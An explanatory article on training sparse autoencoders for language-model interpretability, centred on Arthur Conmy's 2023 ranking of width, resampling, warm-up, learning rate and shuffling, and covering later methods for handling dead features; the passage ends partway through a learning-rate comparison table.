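# Arthur Conmy's 2023 advice on training sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model

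## What did Conmy test, and how did he score the results?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal activations of a larger model from a few active features at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs because many of these features have a meaning people can name. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire gives the examples of one feature that fires on legal boilerplate and another that fires on Python error traces. Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose its size, its learning rate and the order of its data, among other things. On 21 December 2023, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy ranked five of these choices in a short post, *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, where "1L" means a one-layer language model.

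### Why researchers train SAEs

Examining a network's neurons one by one often fails to explain how it works, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, mention a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing that such a neuron is active tells you very little about the text.

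Their favoured explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, or geometrically, its own direction in the space of activations. This works because most concepts are absent from most text, so two concepts that share neurons rarely interfere with each other. If the hypothesis is right, someone interpreting the network should look for more directions than there are neurons, with only a few active on any one token (a word or piece of a word).

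Bricken and colleagues looked for such directions in a one-layer transformer. They trained SAEs on its MLP activations, the outputs of the 512 hidden neurons in the feed-forward part of the layer, and varied the number of features from 512 to 131,072. One feature, in an SAE with 4,096 features, fires on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron that tracks the feature most closely responds to a mix of non-English languages. This example shows that an SAE can find a feature that is hard to see in individual neurons, but they picked it because it was easy to check, so it doesn't show how often this happens. To study that, they also had people and a language model rate features from across the SAE.

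Anthropic did not invent the method. *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, by a member of another team that was training SAEs at the time, traces that team's approach to an earlier interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and a co-author who signs as beren. Conmy started from the Anthropic paper because Bricken and colleagues had included an appendix of training advice, sorted in rough order of importance. They had made their changes at different stages of the project, and the changes could interact, so they offered intuition and anecdotal evidence instead of rigorous ablations, which are experiments that remove one change at a time. Conmy's post is a rough attempt at some of those ablations.

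### How an SAE works

Write x for the list of MLP activations on one token, with one number for each of the model's n neurons. The SAE turns x into a list of feature activations f, and then turns f back into an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

loss = (1/n) ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f‖₁

The SAE subtracts b, a learned vector that serves as a centre for the data, at the start and adds it back at the end. The encoder matrix E has one row of weights per feature. For each feature, the SAE uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the centred activations, then adds that feature's bias from c. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature stays off unless the result is positive. A negative bias therefore sets a threshold that the weighted sum must exceed.

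The decoder matrix D has one column per feature, which is that feature's direction in the model's activation space. The SAE multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds up the results. Training keeps each column at length one. Otherwise, the SAE could halve all its feature activations and double all its decoder columns, which would halve the second term of the loss without changing the reconstruction.

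The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, λ‖f‖₁. Feature activations are never negative, so ‖f‖₁ is their sum, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. Increasing the coefficient λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

Interpreting a value of λ requires knowing how the error is defined. Conmy averaged the squared error over the n inputs, guessing that this would scale better, and Bricken and colleagues describe the same averaging. Summing the squared errors instead would require a λ n times as large to keep the same balance. Conmy's model had 2,048 neurons, so his smallest coefficient, 0.008, would become about 16. He wrote little else about normalization in his post.

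### The two scores

Conmy compared his SAEs on two metrics, L0 and loss recovered. L0 is the average number of features active per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still works when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction.

A language model's own loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. To compute loss recovered, the experimenter measures this loss three times on text that the SAE has not trained on: with the model intact (the clean loss), with zeros in place of the MLP activations (the zero-ablated loss), and with the SAE's output in their place (the spliced loss). Then

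loss recovered = 1 − (spliced loss − clean loss) / (zero-ablated loss − clean loss)

As a hypothetical example, if the clean loss is 3.0 and the zero-ablated loss is 4.0, removing the layer raises the loss by 1.0. If the spliced loss is 3.1, the SAE's errors raise the loss by 0.1, so the loss recovered is 1 − 0.1/1.0, or 90%. A perfect reconstruction would score 100%, one that raised the loss as much as removing the layer would score 0%, and a worse one would score below zero.

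It is easy to improve either L0 or loss recovered at the expense of the other. An SAE that uses thousands of features per token can reconstruct x almost exactly without making it any easier to interpret, while one that never activates a feature has an L0 of zero but explains nothing. Conmy therefore plotted each SAE's L0 against its loss recovered and looked at the Pareto frontier, the set of SAEs that no other SAE beats on both. A training choice counts as good if it moves the points towards lower L0, higher loss recovered, or both.

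Researchers disagreed about how much of the loss an SAE should recover. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 features and a small λ recovered 94.5%. Conmy worried about interpreting a model with 79% of the loss recovered. He cited, without fully endorsing, an argument that the figure should be above 90% because a layer full of zeros is a very weak baseline. Earlier the same month, in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) had debated how much of a model's performance an explanation must account for. Greenblatt put the figure for large models near 99%, but Neel Nanda was unconvinced.

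### The experiments

Anthropic's model was not public, so Conmy used GELU-1L, Neel Nanda's open one-layer transformer. Its 2,048 MLP neurons use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. It was trained on 22 billion tokens, of which 80% were web text and 20% Python code. Nanda (2023) had already trained SAEs on this model for *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. Each SAE had 16,384 features and took about twelve hours to train on one graphics card. Nanda reported 92% loss recovered, and six of the first eight features he inspected, excluding very rare ones, seemed interpretable.

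Nanda's replication was rough, by his own account. His first few SAEs failed because λ was too high and almost every feature died. A bug also let the decoder columns drift away from length one. About 60% of the features in his SAE fired on fewer than one token in ten thousand, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret. Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan of Anthropic later followed up on this finding in a research note on dying features. Nanda also compared each ordinary feature's encoder row with its decoder column and found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction. This supports keeping separate encoder and decoder matrices, since the best direction for detecting a feature need not be the direction the feature contributes.

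Conmy used the same model, batch size and 128-token passages as Nanda, but trained much wider SAEs. He also reset dead features with a version of Anthropic's method, whereas Nanda had simply re-initialised their weights. The three set-ups compare as follows.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Nanda | Conmy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons in the model | 512 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Features in the SAE | 512 to 131,072 | 16,384 | about 65,000 and 131,000 |
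| Features per neuron | 1 to 256 | 8 | about 32 and 64 |
| Batch size | 8,192 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Tokens seen in training | just over 8 billion | 2 billion | about 245 million in most runs |

An SAE with 131,000 features is smaller relative to GELU-1L than to Anthropic's model, because GELU-1L has four times as many neurons. That size is also no longer large, since chanind-goodfire fitted an SAE with 1,048,576 features on a single graphics card by lowering the numerical precision of most of the training arithmetic.

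Conmy could vary λ for each configuration, and he used 0.008, 0.012 and 0.016. Most runs lasted somewhat more than 60,000 steps. At 4,096 tokens a step, 60,000 steps is 245.76 million tokens, which his post gives as "245M". He compared this with 20 billion tokens for Anthropic, but Bricken and colleagues report one million steps with batches of 8,192, or just over 8 billion activation vectors, one per token. Anthropic therefore used about 33 times as many tokens as Conmy's typical run by their figure, or about 80 times as many by his.

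Conmy did not think the short runs had distorted his results, because L0 and loss recovered had generally levelled off, with slight gains in some runs at 75,000 and 100,000 steps. His code also reset dead features at those two steps, the last two of four planned resets, so a run that ended soon after 60,000 steps had gone through only half of them. The short runs may also have missed improvements that neither score would measure, because Bricken and colleagues found that more training data made features subjectively sharper and easier to interpret.

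Conmy computed his scores on a fixed test set of 100 items, which he said should have been larger. If the items were 128-token passages like those in training, each score is based on about 12,800 tokens. The passage length was left over from early testing, and he wished it had been longer. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses 128-token sequences.

### The ranking and its caveats

From these runs Conmy put the five choices in this order, the most important first:

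1. Width, the number of features in the SAE.
2. Resampling, which resets dead features so that they point at inputs the SAE rebuilds badly.
3. Periodic learning-rate warm-up, which makes the parameter updates small at the start of training and again after each resampling, then raises them to normal size. Anthropic's recipe did not include it.
4. The learning rate itself.
5. Shuffling the activations, so that a batch does not come from a few passages. Conmy marked this one "not important?"

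Conmy meant the "best guess" in his title literally. He had run the experiments a month before and decided to write them up only afterwards, so he based his ranking on runs he had not planned as a comparison. He had stopped many of them early. He had not polished the graphs or looked for flaws in his findings, and he preferred a messy post to none. He was also more confident in some findings than others. He said he was unsure about the learning rate, where all the runs he could find had ended very early, and the shuffling result surprised him so much that he did not recommend dropping shuffling.

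The main limitation of Conmy's scores is that they leave out interpretability and usefulness, which he wrote matter most but are much harder to calculate. His ranking therefore covers only effects on L0 and loss recovered, and he didn't test whether a person could make sense of the resulting features. Bricken and colleagues used similar proxies while tuning their SAEs, but they also inspected features by hand and tracked how often each one fired. Such checks matter because a very sparse SAE can still have many uninteresting features. Conmy linked to two SAEs more than ten times as sparse as Nanda's and expected many of their features to respond to just a single token, so a reader would have to filter those out before finding anything of interest.

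### Reception

The few readers who commented were pleased. One called such a post long overdue and guessed that advice with detailed results and code was about ten times as useful as the usual way of reporting these insights. Both the post and the code were provisional. Conmy listed possible improvements in *A quick SAE implementation*, including a better way of resetting dead features and a library that would install properly.

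*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) mainly followed Conmy's implementation for its SAEs, along with his resampling and learning-rate schedule. Conmy and Nanda later developed SAEs at Google DeepMind. There, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues changed the architecture in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* and got a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than the standard design. By November 2025, Stevens's *Training SAEs*, a page of practical tips much like Conmy's, recommended longer papers from OpenAI and Google as the best references.

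## How should dead features be handled?

Conmy ranked resampling second only to width. The two are linked because a dead feature adds nothing to the reconstruction but still takes up memory and computation, so an SAE with 131,000 features, half of them dead, can represent no more than one with 65,500. Anthropic used resampling to deal with dead features in October 2023, but by April 2024 it had changed the rest of its training set-up and no longer resampled.

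### Why features die

Senthooran Rajamanoharan gives the usual explanation for dead features in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a 2024 collection of research notes. Each time a feature fires, the L1 penalty pushes its activation down. If the feature does little for the reconstruction, nothing offsets that push, and it fires less and less often. On tokens where it is off, a small change to its encoder weights leaves the ReLU's output at zero, so those weights get no gradient. Its decoder column gets none either, because the SAE multiplies that column by an activation of zero. Once the feature is off on every token, training no longer updates its own weights.

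Templeton, Batson and Henighan found traces of this process in the very rare features with nearly identical encoder directions that had puzzled Nanda. They reported in the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, that these features put almost all their encoder weight on the few transformer neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. Those neurons have a steady non-zero value after the SAE subtracts its bias b, so encoder weights of the opposite sign lower a feature's activation on every token, just as a more negative bias would. The researchers concluded that the L1 penalty was killing features before they reached a useful direction.

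Bricken and colleagues found that the number of dead features also depended on the optimiser, and was higher with high learning rates, small batches, repetitive data and longer training.

Percentages of dead features from different sources are hard to compare because researchers wait different lengths of time before they call a feature dead. Bricken and colleagues waited 12,500 steps, or about 102 million tokens. Anthropic waited 2 million tokens in January 2024 and 10 million in April. A feature that fires about once in 5 million tokens would often count as dead under the January rule and usually as alive under the other two.

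### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues replaced dead features in six steps:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they listed the features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. They computed the SAE's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs, to see which ones it handled worst.
3. They gave each input a probability of selection proportional to the square of its loss. Squaring favours the worst cases: an input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to come up.
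4. For each dead feature, they drew one input with these probabilities, scaled it to length one and made it the feature's decoder column. The feature then pointed at something the SAE rebuilt badly.
5. They made the same input the feature's encoder row, scaled to 0.2 times the average length of the live features' rows, and set the feature's encoder bias to zero. With such a short row, the new feature fires only weakly, on inputs similar to the chosen one, and so disturbs the rest of the SAE very little.
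6. They reset the Adam optimiser's records for every weight and bias they had changed. Adam sizes its updates using running averages of past gradients, and the old averages belonged to the feature they had just replaced.

This resampling lowered the total loss and produced more features of the kind that are usually interpretable. It worked better than leaving dead features alone or giving them new random weights. But it also caused sudden spikes in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge. Their SAEs trained for a million steps, with 900,000 left to settle after the last reset.

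Conmy's runs were far shorter, but he saw a similar benefit. He reset dead features at 20,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps, choosing the inputs slightly differently to save memory. He wrote in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* that loss recovered jumped at these points in almost all his runs. L0 also shot up, but it quickly fell back to only slightly above its previous level.

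He then tried plain random reinitialisation on several SAEs with 131,000 features. L0 fell slightly, but loss recovered fell a lot. This comparison is better evidence than the jumps, because many of his runs also cut the learning rate at each reset, which could explain part of a jump. The comparison included runs with Anthropic-style resampling but no learning-rate changes, and from these he judged that the resampling method mattered more than the learning-rate changes. He did not report a run with no resampling. Random weights probably did poorly because a random direction among 2,048 neurons rarely matches anything in the data, so the penalty soon kills the feature again.

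### Ghost grads

Resampling replaces dead features abruptly, a few times per run. In the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton proposed giving them a gradient at every step instead. Their method, ghost grads, adds a term to the loss:

1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the residual r = x − x̂, the part of the input it failed to rebuild.
2. Run it again with only the dead features, replacing the ReLU with an exponential function. The exponential is positive and rising everywhere, so even a feature whose input to the ReLU is far below zero gets a gradient.
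3. Scale the output of this second run to half the length of r, treating the scale factor as a constant when computing gradients.
4. Compute the mean squared error between r and the scaled output.
5. Rescale that error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, again treating the loss as a constant.
6. Add the result to the total loss.

The gradient turns the dead features towards whatever the live features fail to reconstruct. The dead features' combined output is always shorter than r, so the gradient also tends to increase their activations until they fire again.

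Jermyn and Templeton reported that ghost grads left very few dead features, often none, and gave results at least as good as resampling for the same number of live features. Ghost grads roughly doubled the computation, but they thought the method was worthwhile for very large SAEs, where more than half the features could be dead even with resampling. A smaller SAE with ghost grads could then have the same number of live features and require less computation.

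In February, Tom Conerly reported that a bug had marked every feature as dead for an initial stretch of training, so all of them had received ghost grads. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Conerly added that ghost grads were a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones. The March 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* withdrew the recommendation to use ghost grads, because other changes and bug fixes had eliminated the gain.

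Rajamanoharan's tests at Google DeepMind suggest why the bug helped. He trained SAEs on models ranging from GELU-1L, which Conmy used, to Pythia-2.8B. The original ghost grads worked better than no remedy, but typically gave a worse trade-off between loss recovered and L0 than resampling did. He derived the gradient and found that the update to each dead feature grew as the number of dead features shrank. Ghost grads scale the dead features' combined output to a fixed fraction of the residual, so a single dead feature in a wide SAE gets an update orders of magnitude larger than it would if there were thousands.

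He fixed this by multiplying the extra loss by the fraction of features that were dead. This made ghost grads competitive with resampling, though neither was clearly better overall. It also removed the benefit of treating every feature as dead at the start. With the original loss, results had kept improving as he extended that phase from zero to 100,000 steps. He conjectured that Anthropic's bug had helped by spreading the oversized updates over more features.

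Google DeepMind kept resampling as its default. On GELU-1L, resampling did comparatively better on MLP activations, which Conmy used, while ghost grads did better on the MLP layer's output. Rajamanoharan could not explain the difference and thought imperfect tuning might be responsible. Ghost grads also made some runs diverge when a supposedly dead feature fired strongly and the exponential magnified it. Rajamanoharan stopped this by capping the exponential at one.

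### Anthropic's April 2024 recipe

In the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Templeton and colleagues described a set-up that needed neither method. They no longer subtracted b from the input, and they changed the sparsity penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

Here dᵢ is feature i's decoder column. Multiplying each activation by its column's length replaces the 2023 rule that every column must have length one. This closes the same loophole but lets the lengths change during training. The team believed this was their most important change.

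Both biases start at zero. The decoder columns start in random directions with a small fixed length, for which 0.1 is a reasonable choice, and the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each feature initially detects the same direction that it writes. The coefficient λ rises from zero to its final value, 5 by default, over the first 5% of training. The rest of the recipe is fairly ordinary:

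- 200,000 steps by default, with batches of 2,048 or 4,096
- the Adam optimiser with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and no weight decay
- a learning rate of 0.00005, falling linearly to zero over the last 20% of training
- a cap of 1 on the length of the gradient
- shuffled data, scaled so that the average input has length √n and λ keeps its meaning from one model to another

Fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end. The team had seen no improvement in loss from adding resampling or ghost grads, though they thought that resampling features of low value might still help. On the MLP activations of a one-layer model, SAEs with 131,072 features gave these results:

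| λ | L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 98.3% |
| 5 | 38.7 | 96.4% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 91.4% |

Each of these runs used about 819 million tokens, a tenth as many as Anthropic used in 2023. The old set-up had often produced many dead or nearly identical features when the autoencoder was wide.

Anthropic did not test every change separately, so it is unclear which of them kept the features alive. Raising λ gradually fits the February diagnosis well, because it gives features time to reach a useful direction before the penalty takes full effect. The new penalty is probably not enough by itself, since *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) used it in standard ReLU SAEs and still found about 20% of features dead at a width of 4,096.

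### TopK autoencoders

At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) removed the L1 penalty in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, which first appeared in 2024. They instead used a TopK activation function, which keeps the k largest feature activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses L0 directly and has no λ to tune.

Features also die in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, so the penalty cannot be the only cause. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features were dead in a TopK SAE with about 2 million features on GPT-2 small, where k was 32. A feature whose activation never ranks among the k largest gets no gradient, even if that activation is positive before the selection.

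Gao and colleagues found two effective countermeasures. One was to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, as Anthropic also did. The other was an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which resembles ghost grads:

total loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖e − ê‖²

The error e is x − x̂, and ê is a reconstruction of e from the dead features with the largest activations, typically 512 of them. The coefficient α is typically 1/32. AuxK needs no exponential. It reuses the encoder's output, so it adds only about 10% to the compute needed for training. With both measures, 7% of features were dead in an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4.

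In the same paper, Gao and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs to compare with the TopK ones. On GPT-2 small, they resampled the ReLU SAEs four times. On GPT-4, they replaced resampling with Anthropic's new penalty and the gradual rise of λ. Both sets of ReLU SAEs had few dead features, about as many as the TopK ones or fewer. Resampling could therefore still keep the number of dead features low when tuned well, but the newer recipe did so without interrupting training.

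### Keeping features active from the start

Anthropic's next recipe, described by Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues in the January 2025 issue of *Circuits Updates*, added more protection against dead features. It used a JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold and outputs zero below it. It also added a "pre-act loss", a small penalty on each feature that does not fire. The penalty depends on how far the feature falls short of its threshold and is weighted by the length of its decoder column. Since most features are off on most tokens, the penalty applies almost all the time, so its coefficient is tiny, 0.000003.

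They also set each feature's encoder bias from a sample of data, so that the feature initially fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, where m is the number of features. In an SAE with a million features, each one initially fires on 1% of inputs, and about 10,000 fire on each input. They then raised the sparsity coefficient over all of training instead of the first 5%. The team called the pre-act loss extremely helpful against dead features and thought the bias setting important, but did not publish tests of either alone.

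Later work explains why the starting point matters so much. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical TopK SAEs on many kinds of model. Almost no features died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Many had been dead before training began. If w is a feature's encoder row and μ is the average input, the weighted sum that decides whether the feature fires has two parts when the biases are zero:

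w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part is the same for every input. If it is strongly negative, no input can lift the total above zero. Simon and colleagues measured the problem by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random encoder rows, they derived the probability that the ReLU keeps a feature off on every one of N inputs:

P(dead) = Φ(−C/γ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 when N is 100,000. The formula predicts that one feature in 100,000 is dead at γ = 1, and about a third of features are dead at γ = 10. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features dead in this way at the start.

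Training can revive these features only by moving the bias b towards μ, which takes a long time when μ is large. AuxK does little for them because it applies a ReLU before using the dead features. Starting b at the centre of the data works much better. This cut the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost none on ESM3, a protein model. Bricken and colleagues initialised b this way in 2023, but did not know when it mattered.

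This mechanism probably had little to do with the dead features in Conmy's experiments. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead features on every language model they tried. They also did not analyse features that die during training because of a sparsity penalty, and Conmy's features could have died that way.

Dead features are also more common where activations vary in relatively few directions, as the outputs of attention layers do, according to Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. A randomly initialised feature then points partly in directions along which the activations hardly vary. They instead initialised features within the directions of greatest variation. They also switched to SparseAdam, an optimiser that skips weights with zero gradient and so does not keep updating inactive features using averages of past gradients.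 Together, these changes reduced dead features from 87% to under 1% in an SAE with a million features on Llama-3.1-8B. They have not established that the small number of directions causes features to die.

Their results also give a reason not to judge a method by its count of dead features. At the largest sizes, the new initialisation alone left more features dead than AuxK did, but reconstructed the activations better. Many of the features that AuxK revived contributed little.

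### Is resampling still needed?

Most current methods try to prevent features from dying. Brzozowski and Chung constrain the inner product of each feature's encoder row and decoder column to exactly one, the value a feature acting alone needs to reconstruct an input perfectly when there are no biases. Their SAEs had almost no dead features on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B without resampling or an auxiliary loss, both of which they regard as treatments for a symptom.

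Dead features remain a problem, though. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, includes tests of BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features across a batch. Even with an auxiliary loss, dead features increased when L0 was as low as 15. Most of these features still fired, but too rarely to count as alive, much like the very rare features seen in 2023.

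None of the sample configurations in Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAELens library, includes resampling. The guide recommends BatchTopK and JumpReLU and labels the standard L1 design "legacy". Its sample L1 run follows Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, in which λ rises gradually to 5 over the first 5% of training. Its JumpReLU example includes the pre-act loss.

Resampling was therefore a good fix for the 2023 set-up, which applied the full L1 penalty from the first step to features whose encoder and decoder began in unrelated directions. Conmy was right to rank it highly for the SAEs he was training, but someone starting from a current recipe has little reason to add it. AuxK still uses the idea of directing dead features at whatever the SAE reconstructs badly, but does so continuously.

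## Which width, learning rate, data order and scaling work?

### Width

Conmy ranked width above resampling because he considered wide SAEs crucial for high loss recovered at a low L0. In *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, he supported this with a plot from Anthropic rather than from his own runs. The plot connects SAEs with the same λ but different widths. His worry about Anthropic's main SAE, which recovered only 79% of the loss, fits this view because that SAE had just 4,096 features.

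Extra features help because they let the SAE give rarer concepts their own directions. Bricken and colleagues kept finding new and rarer features as they widened their SAEs, and concluded that the layer contained more features than they had found.

The computation needed to train an SAE grows with its width (the number of features) multiplied by the number of training steps. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between the two. They trained SAEs of many widths and run lengths on the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads from and adds to) of a four-layer transformer, and compared their training loss at λ = 5. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. With the best division, the loss fell roughly as a power law in the amount of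 computation. The best number of features and the best number of steps also grew as power laws, with features growing somewhat faster, so extra computation should go into both, with slightly more going to width.

In the April update, Anthropic's researchers also report cases where halving the number of features and training for twice as long changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. Plots like Conmy's therefore need careful reading, because two SAEs with almost the same training loss can be far apart on the L0 axis.

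Very wide SAEs also waste many of their features. Templeton and colleagues used the April 2024 recipe, which had left fewer than 1% of features dead in smaller runs, and got these results on Claude 3 Sonnet:

| Features | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The widest SAE had 32 times as many features as the narrowest, but only about 11 times as many live ones.

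A wider SAE can have fewer live features. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) trained standard SAEs of two widths on the residual stream in the middle of Pythia-2.8B. Those with 49,152 features kept between 18,000 and 34,000 alive and recovered about 96% of the loss. Those with 196,608 features kept between 2,000 and 19,500 alive and recovered 84% to 90%. The values of λ also differed, so width may not explain the whole difference, but the team chose narrower SAEs for these sites after seeing many features die.

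Conmy's widths of about 65,000 and 131,000 would still be ordinary today. The largest SAEs described here are from 2024, when Anthropic trained one with 34 million features and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) includes hundreds of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with widths from about 16,000 to a million. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers the same range for Gemma 3. The model card for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a similar release for Alibaba's Qwen models, has SAEs with 32,000 to 128,000 features. These are 16 to 64 times the size of the activations they rebuild, compared with 32 and 64 times for Conmy's SAEs.

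More recent evidence mostly supports Conmy on the scores he used. On Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that wider SAEs reconstructed better at a given L0, with no significant effect on an automated interpretability score. But the size of the gain depends on the layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of two models. The reconstruction error fell with width at a rate that varied with the geometry of each layer's activations. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, the rate depended on how many dimensions the data actually occupied, and the error left at the largest width depended on how curved the data were. A sum of a few straight directions only approximates a curved surface, so extra features may never remove all of the error. Researchers therefore can't use a result from a one-layer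 model to predict how much width will help in the middle of a large one.

chanind-goodfire found no detectable benefit from width on a more practical test, which measures how well a classifier can label text using only a few SAE features. Twelve SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, with 32,768 to 524,288 features and different amounts of training data, scored between 0.775 and 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. The test could not detect differences smaller than 0.028, so width may have had a smaller effect than that.

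### Learning-rate warm-up

Conmy's periodic warm-up started at a tenth of the normal learning rate η and rose to η over 1,000 steps along a cosine curve, both at the start of training and after each resampling. If t is the number of steps since the start or the last resampling, the schedule is

learning rate = η × [0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − cos(πt/1000)) / 2] for t up to 1,000

and η after that. For his usual rate of 0.0012, this gives:

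| Steps since start or resampling | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00012 |
| 250 | 0.00028 |
| 500 | 0.00066 |
| 750 | 0.00104 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 |

A run of 60,000 steps has three learning-rate warm-ups, at the start and at steps 20,000 and 50,000. Together they reduce training by the equivalent of 1,350 steps at the full rate, only about 2% of the run.

Conmy reported that warm-up gave a "reasonable jump" in loss recovered for SAEs with 131,000 features, but he didn't quantify the gain. He repeated the comparison with about 65,000 features. The runs without warm-up had trained for longer, so extra training can't explain the advantage. He always used warm-up both at the start of training and after a reset, so his runs don't separate the effects of the two.

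Both may help because Adam's running averages have almost no history just after a start or a reset, so the first update to each weight is about as large as the learning rate or larger, however small the gradient. A decoder column in Conmy's SAEs had 2,048 entries and a length of one. If every entry moves by 0.0012, the column moves by about 5% of its length in a single step. At a tenth of that learning rate, it moves by about 0.5%.

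Conmy noted that Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, had added warm-up to his own SAE code at about the same time. Marks used a short linear warm-up at the start of training because Adam otherwise killed too many features in the first few steps, before its averages had settled.

In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used Conmy's schedule unchanged, including the cut to a tenth of the learning rate after each resampling. They used it both for standard SAEs and for Gated SAEs, which compute whether a feature is on separately from how strongly it fires. Once researchers stopped resampling, they no longer needed the repeated warm-ups, but they kept the one at the start. Lieberum and colleagues raised the rate from a tenth of its full value to the full value over the first 1,000 steps, again along a cosine curve, and McDougall and colleagues did the same. *Diminishing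 Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of how SAEs change with more training data, also used 1,000 warm-up steps. None of these papers includes a run without warm-up, so Conmy's rough comparison remains the most direct evidence here that it helps.

### Learning rate

Conmy chose a learning rate of 0.0012, though without much confidence. This was slightly above the 0.001 he reported Anthropic using. Lower rates made features less likely to die quickly. However, his runs with lower rates seemed to be heading for a higher L0 without recovering more of the loss, though the differences looked small.

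These runs had also ended very early, which seriously weakens the comparison because a lower learning rate needs more steps to make the same progress. Bricken and colleagues had varied the learning rate and the number of steps together, and found that with long enough training, lower rates gave a lower total loss and more of the features that are usually interpretable. Conmy's runs at lower rates may have been too short to bring L0 down.

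The closest thing to a direct check came four months later, in a paper Conmy co-wrote. Rajamanoharan and colleagues swept learning rates for standard SAEs on the MLP activations of GELU-1L, the same model and site, and chose 0.0003, a quarter of his value. But they trained for 300,000 steps (about 1.2 billion tokens), five times as long as Conmy's typical run. They also set Adam's β₁ to zero, which removes momentum, the averaging of recent gradients that smooths the direction of each update. Their result agrees with Anthropic's about longer runs, but it doesn't establish that 0.0003 would have been the best choice for Conmy's 60,000 steps.

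The same paper casts doubt on Conmy's view that his runs had been long enough. Its training curves generally levelled off after just over a billion tokens, by which point resampling no longer produced gains. Conmy's typical run used a quarter as many tokens. Resampling also made sweeps hard to interpret, since each reset raised both L0 and loss recovered. Two runs stopped on either side of a reset can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the learning rate.

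But the team went back to higher learning rates for larger models, using 0.001 for standard SAEs on Pythia-2.8B and 0.00075 on Gemma-7B, after changing how they scaled the reconstruction error. The Pareto frontier looked no different, so they did not tune the rate further.

Later recipes mostly use lower rates than Conmy did:

| | Learning rate | Batch size | Tokens in training |
|---|---|---|---|
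| Bricken and colleagues | 0.001 | 8,192 | just over 8 billion |
| Conmy | 0.0012 | 4,096 | about 245 million |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, GELU-1L | 0.0003 | 4,096 | about 1.2 billion |
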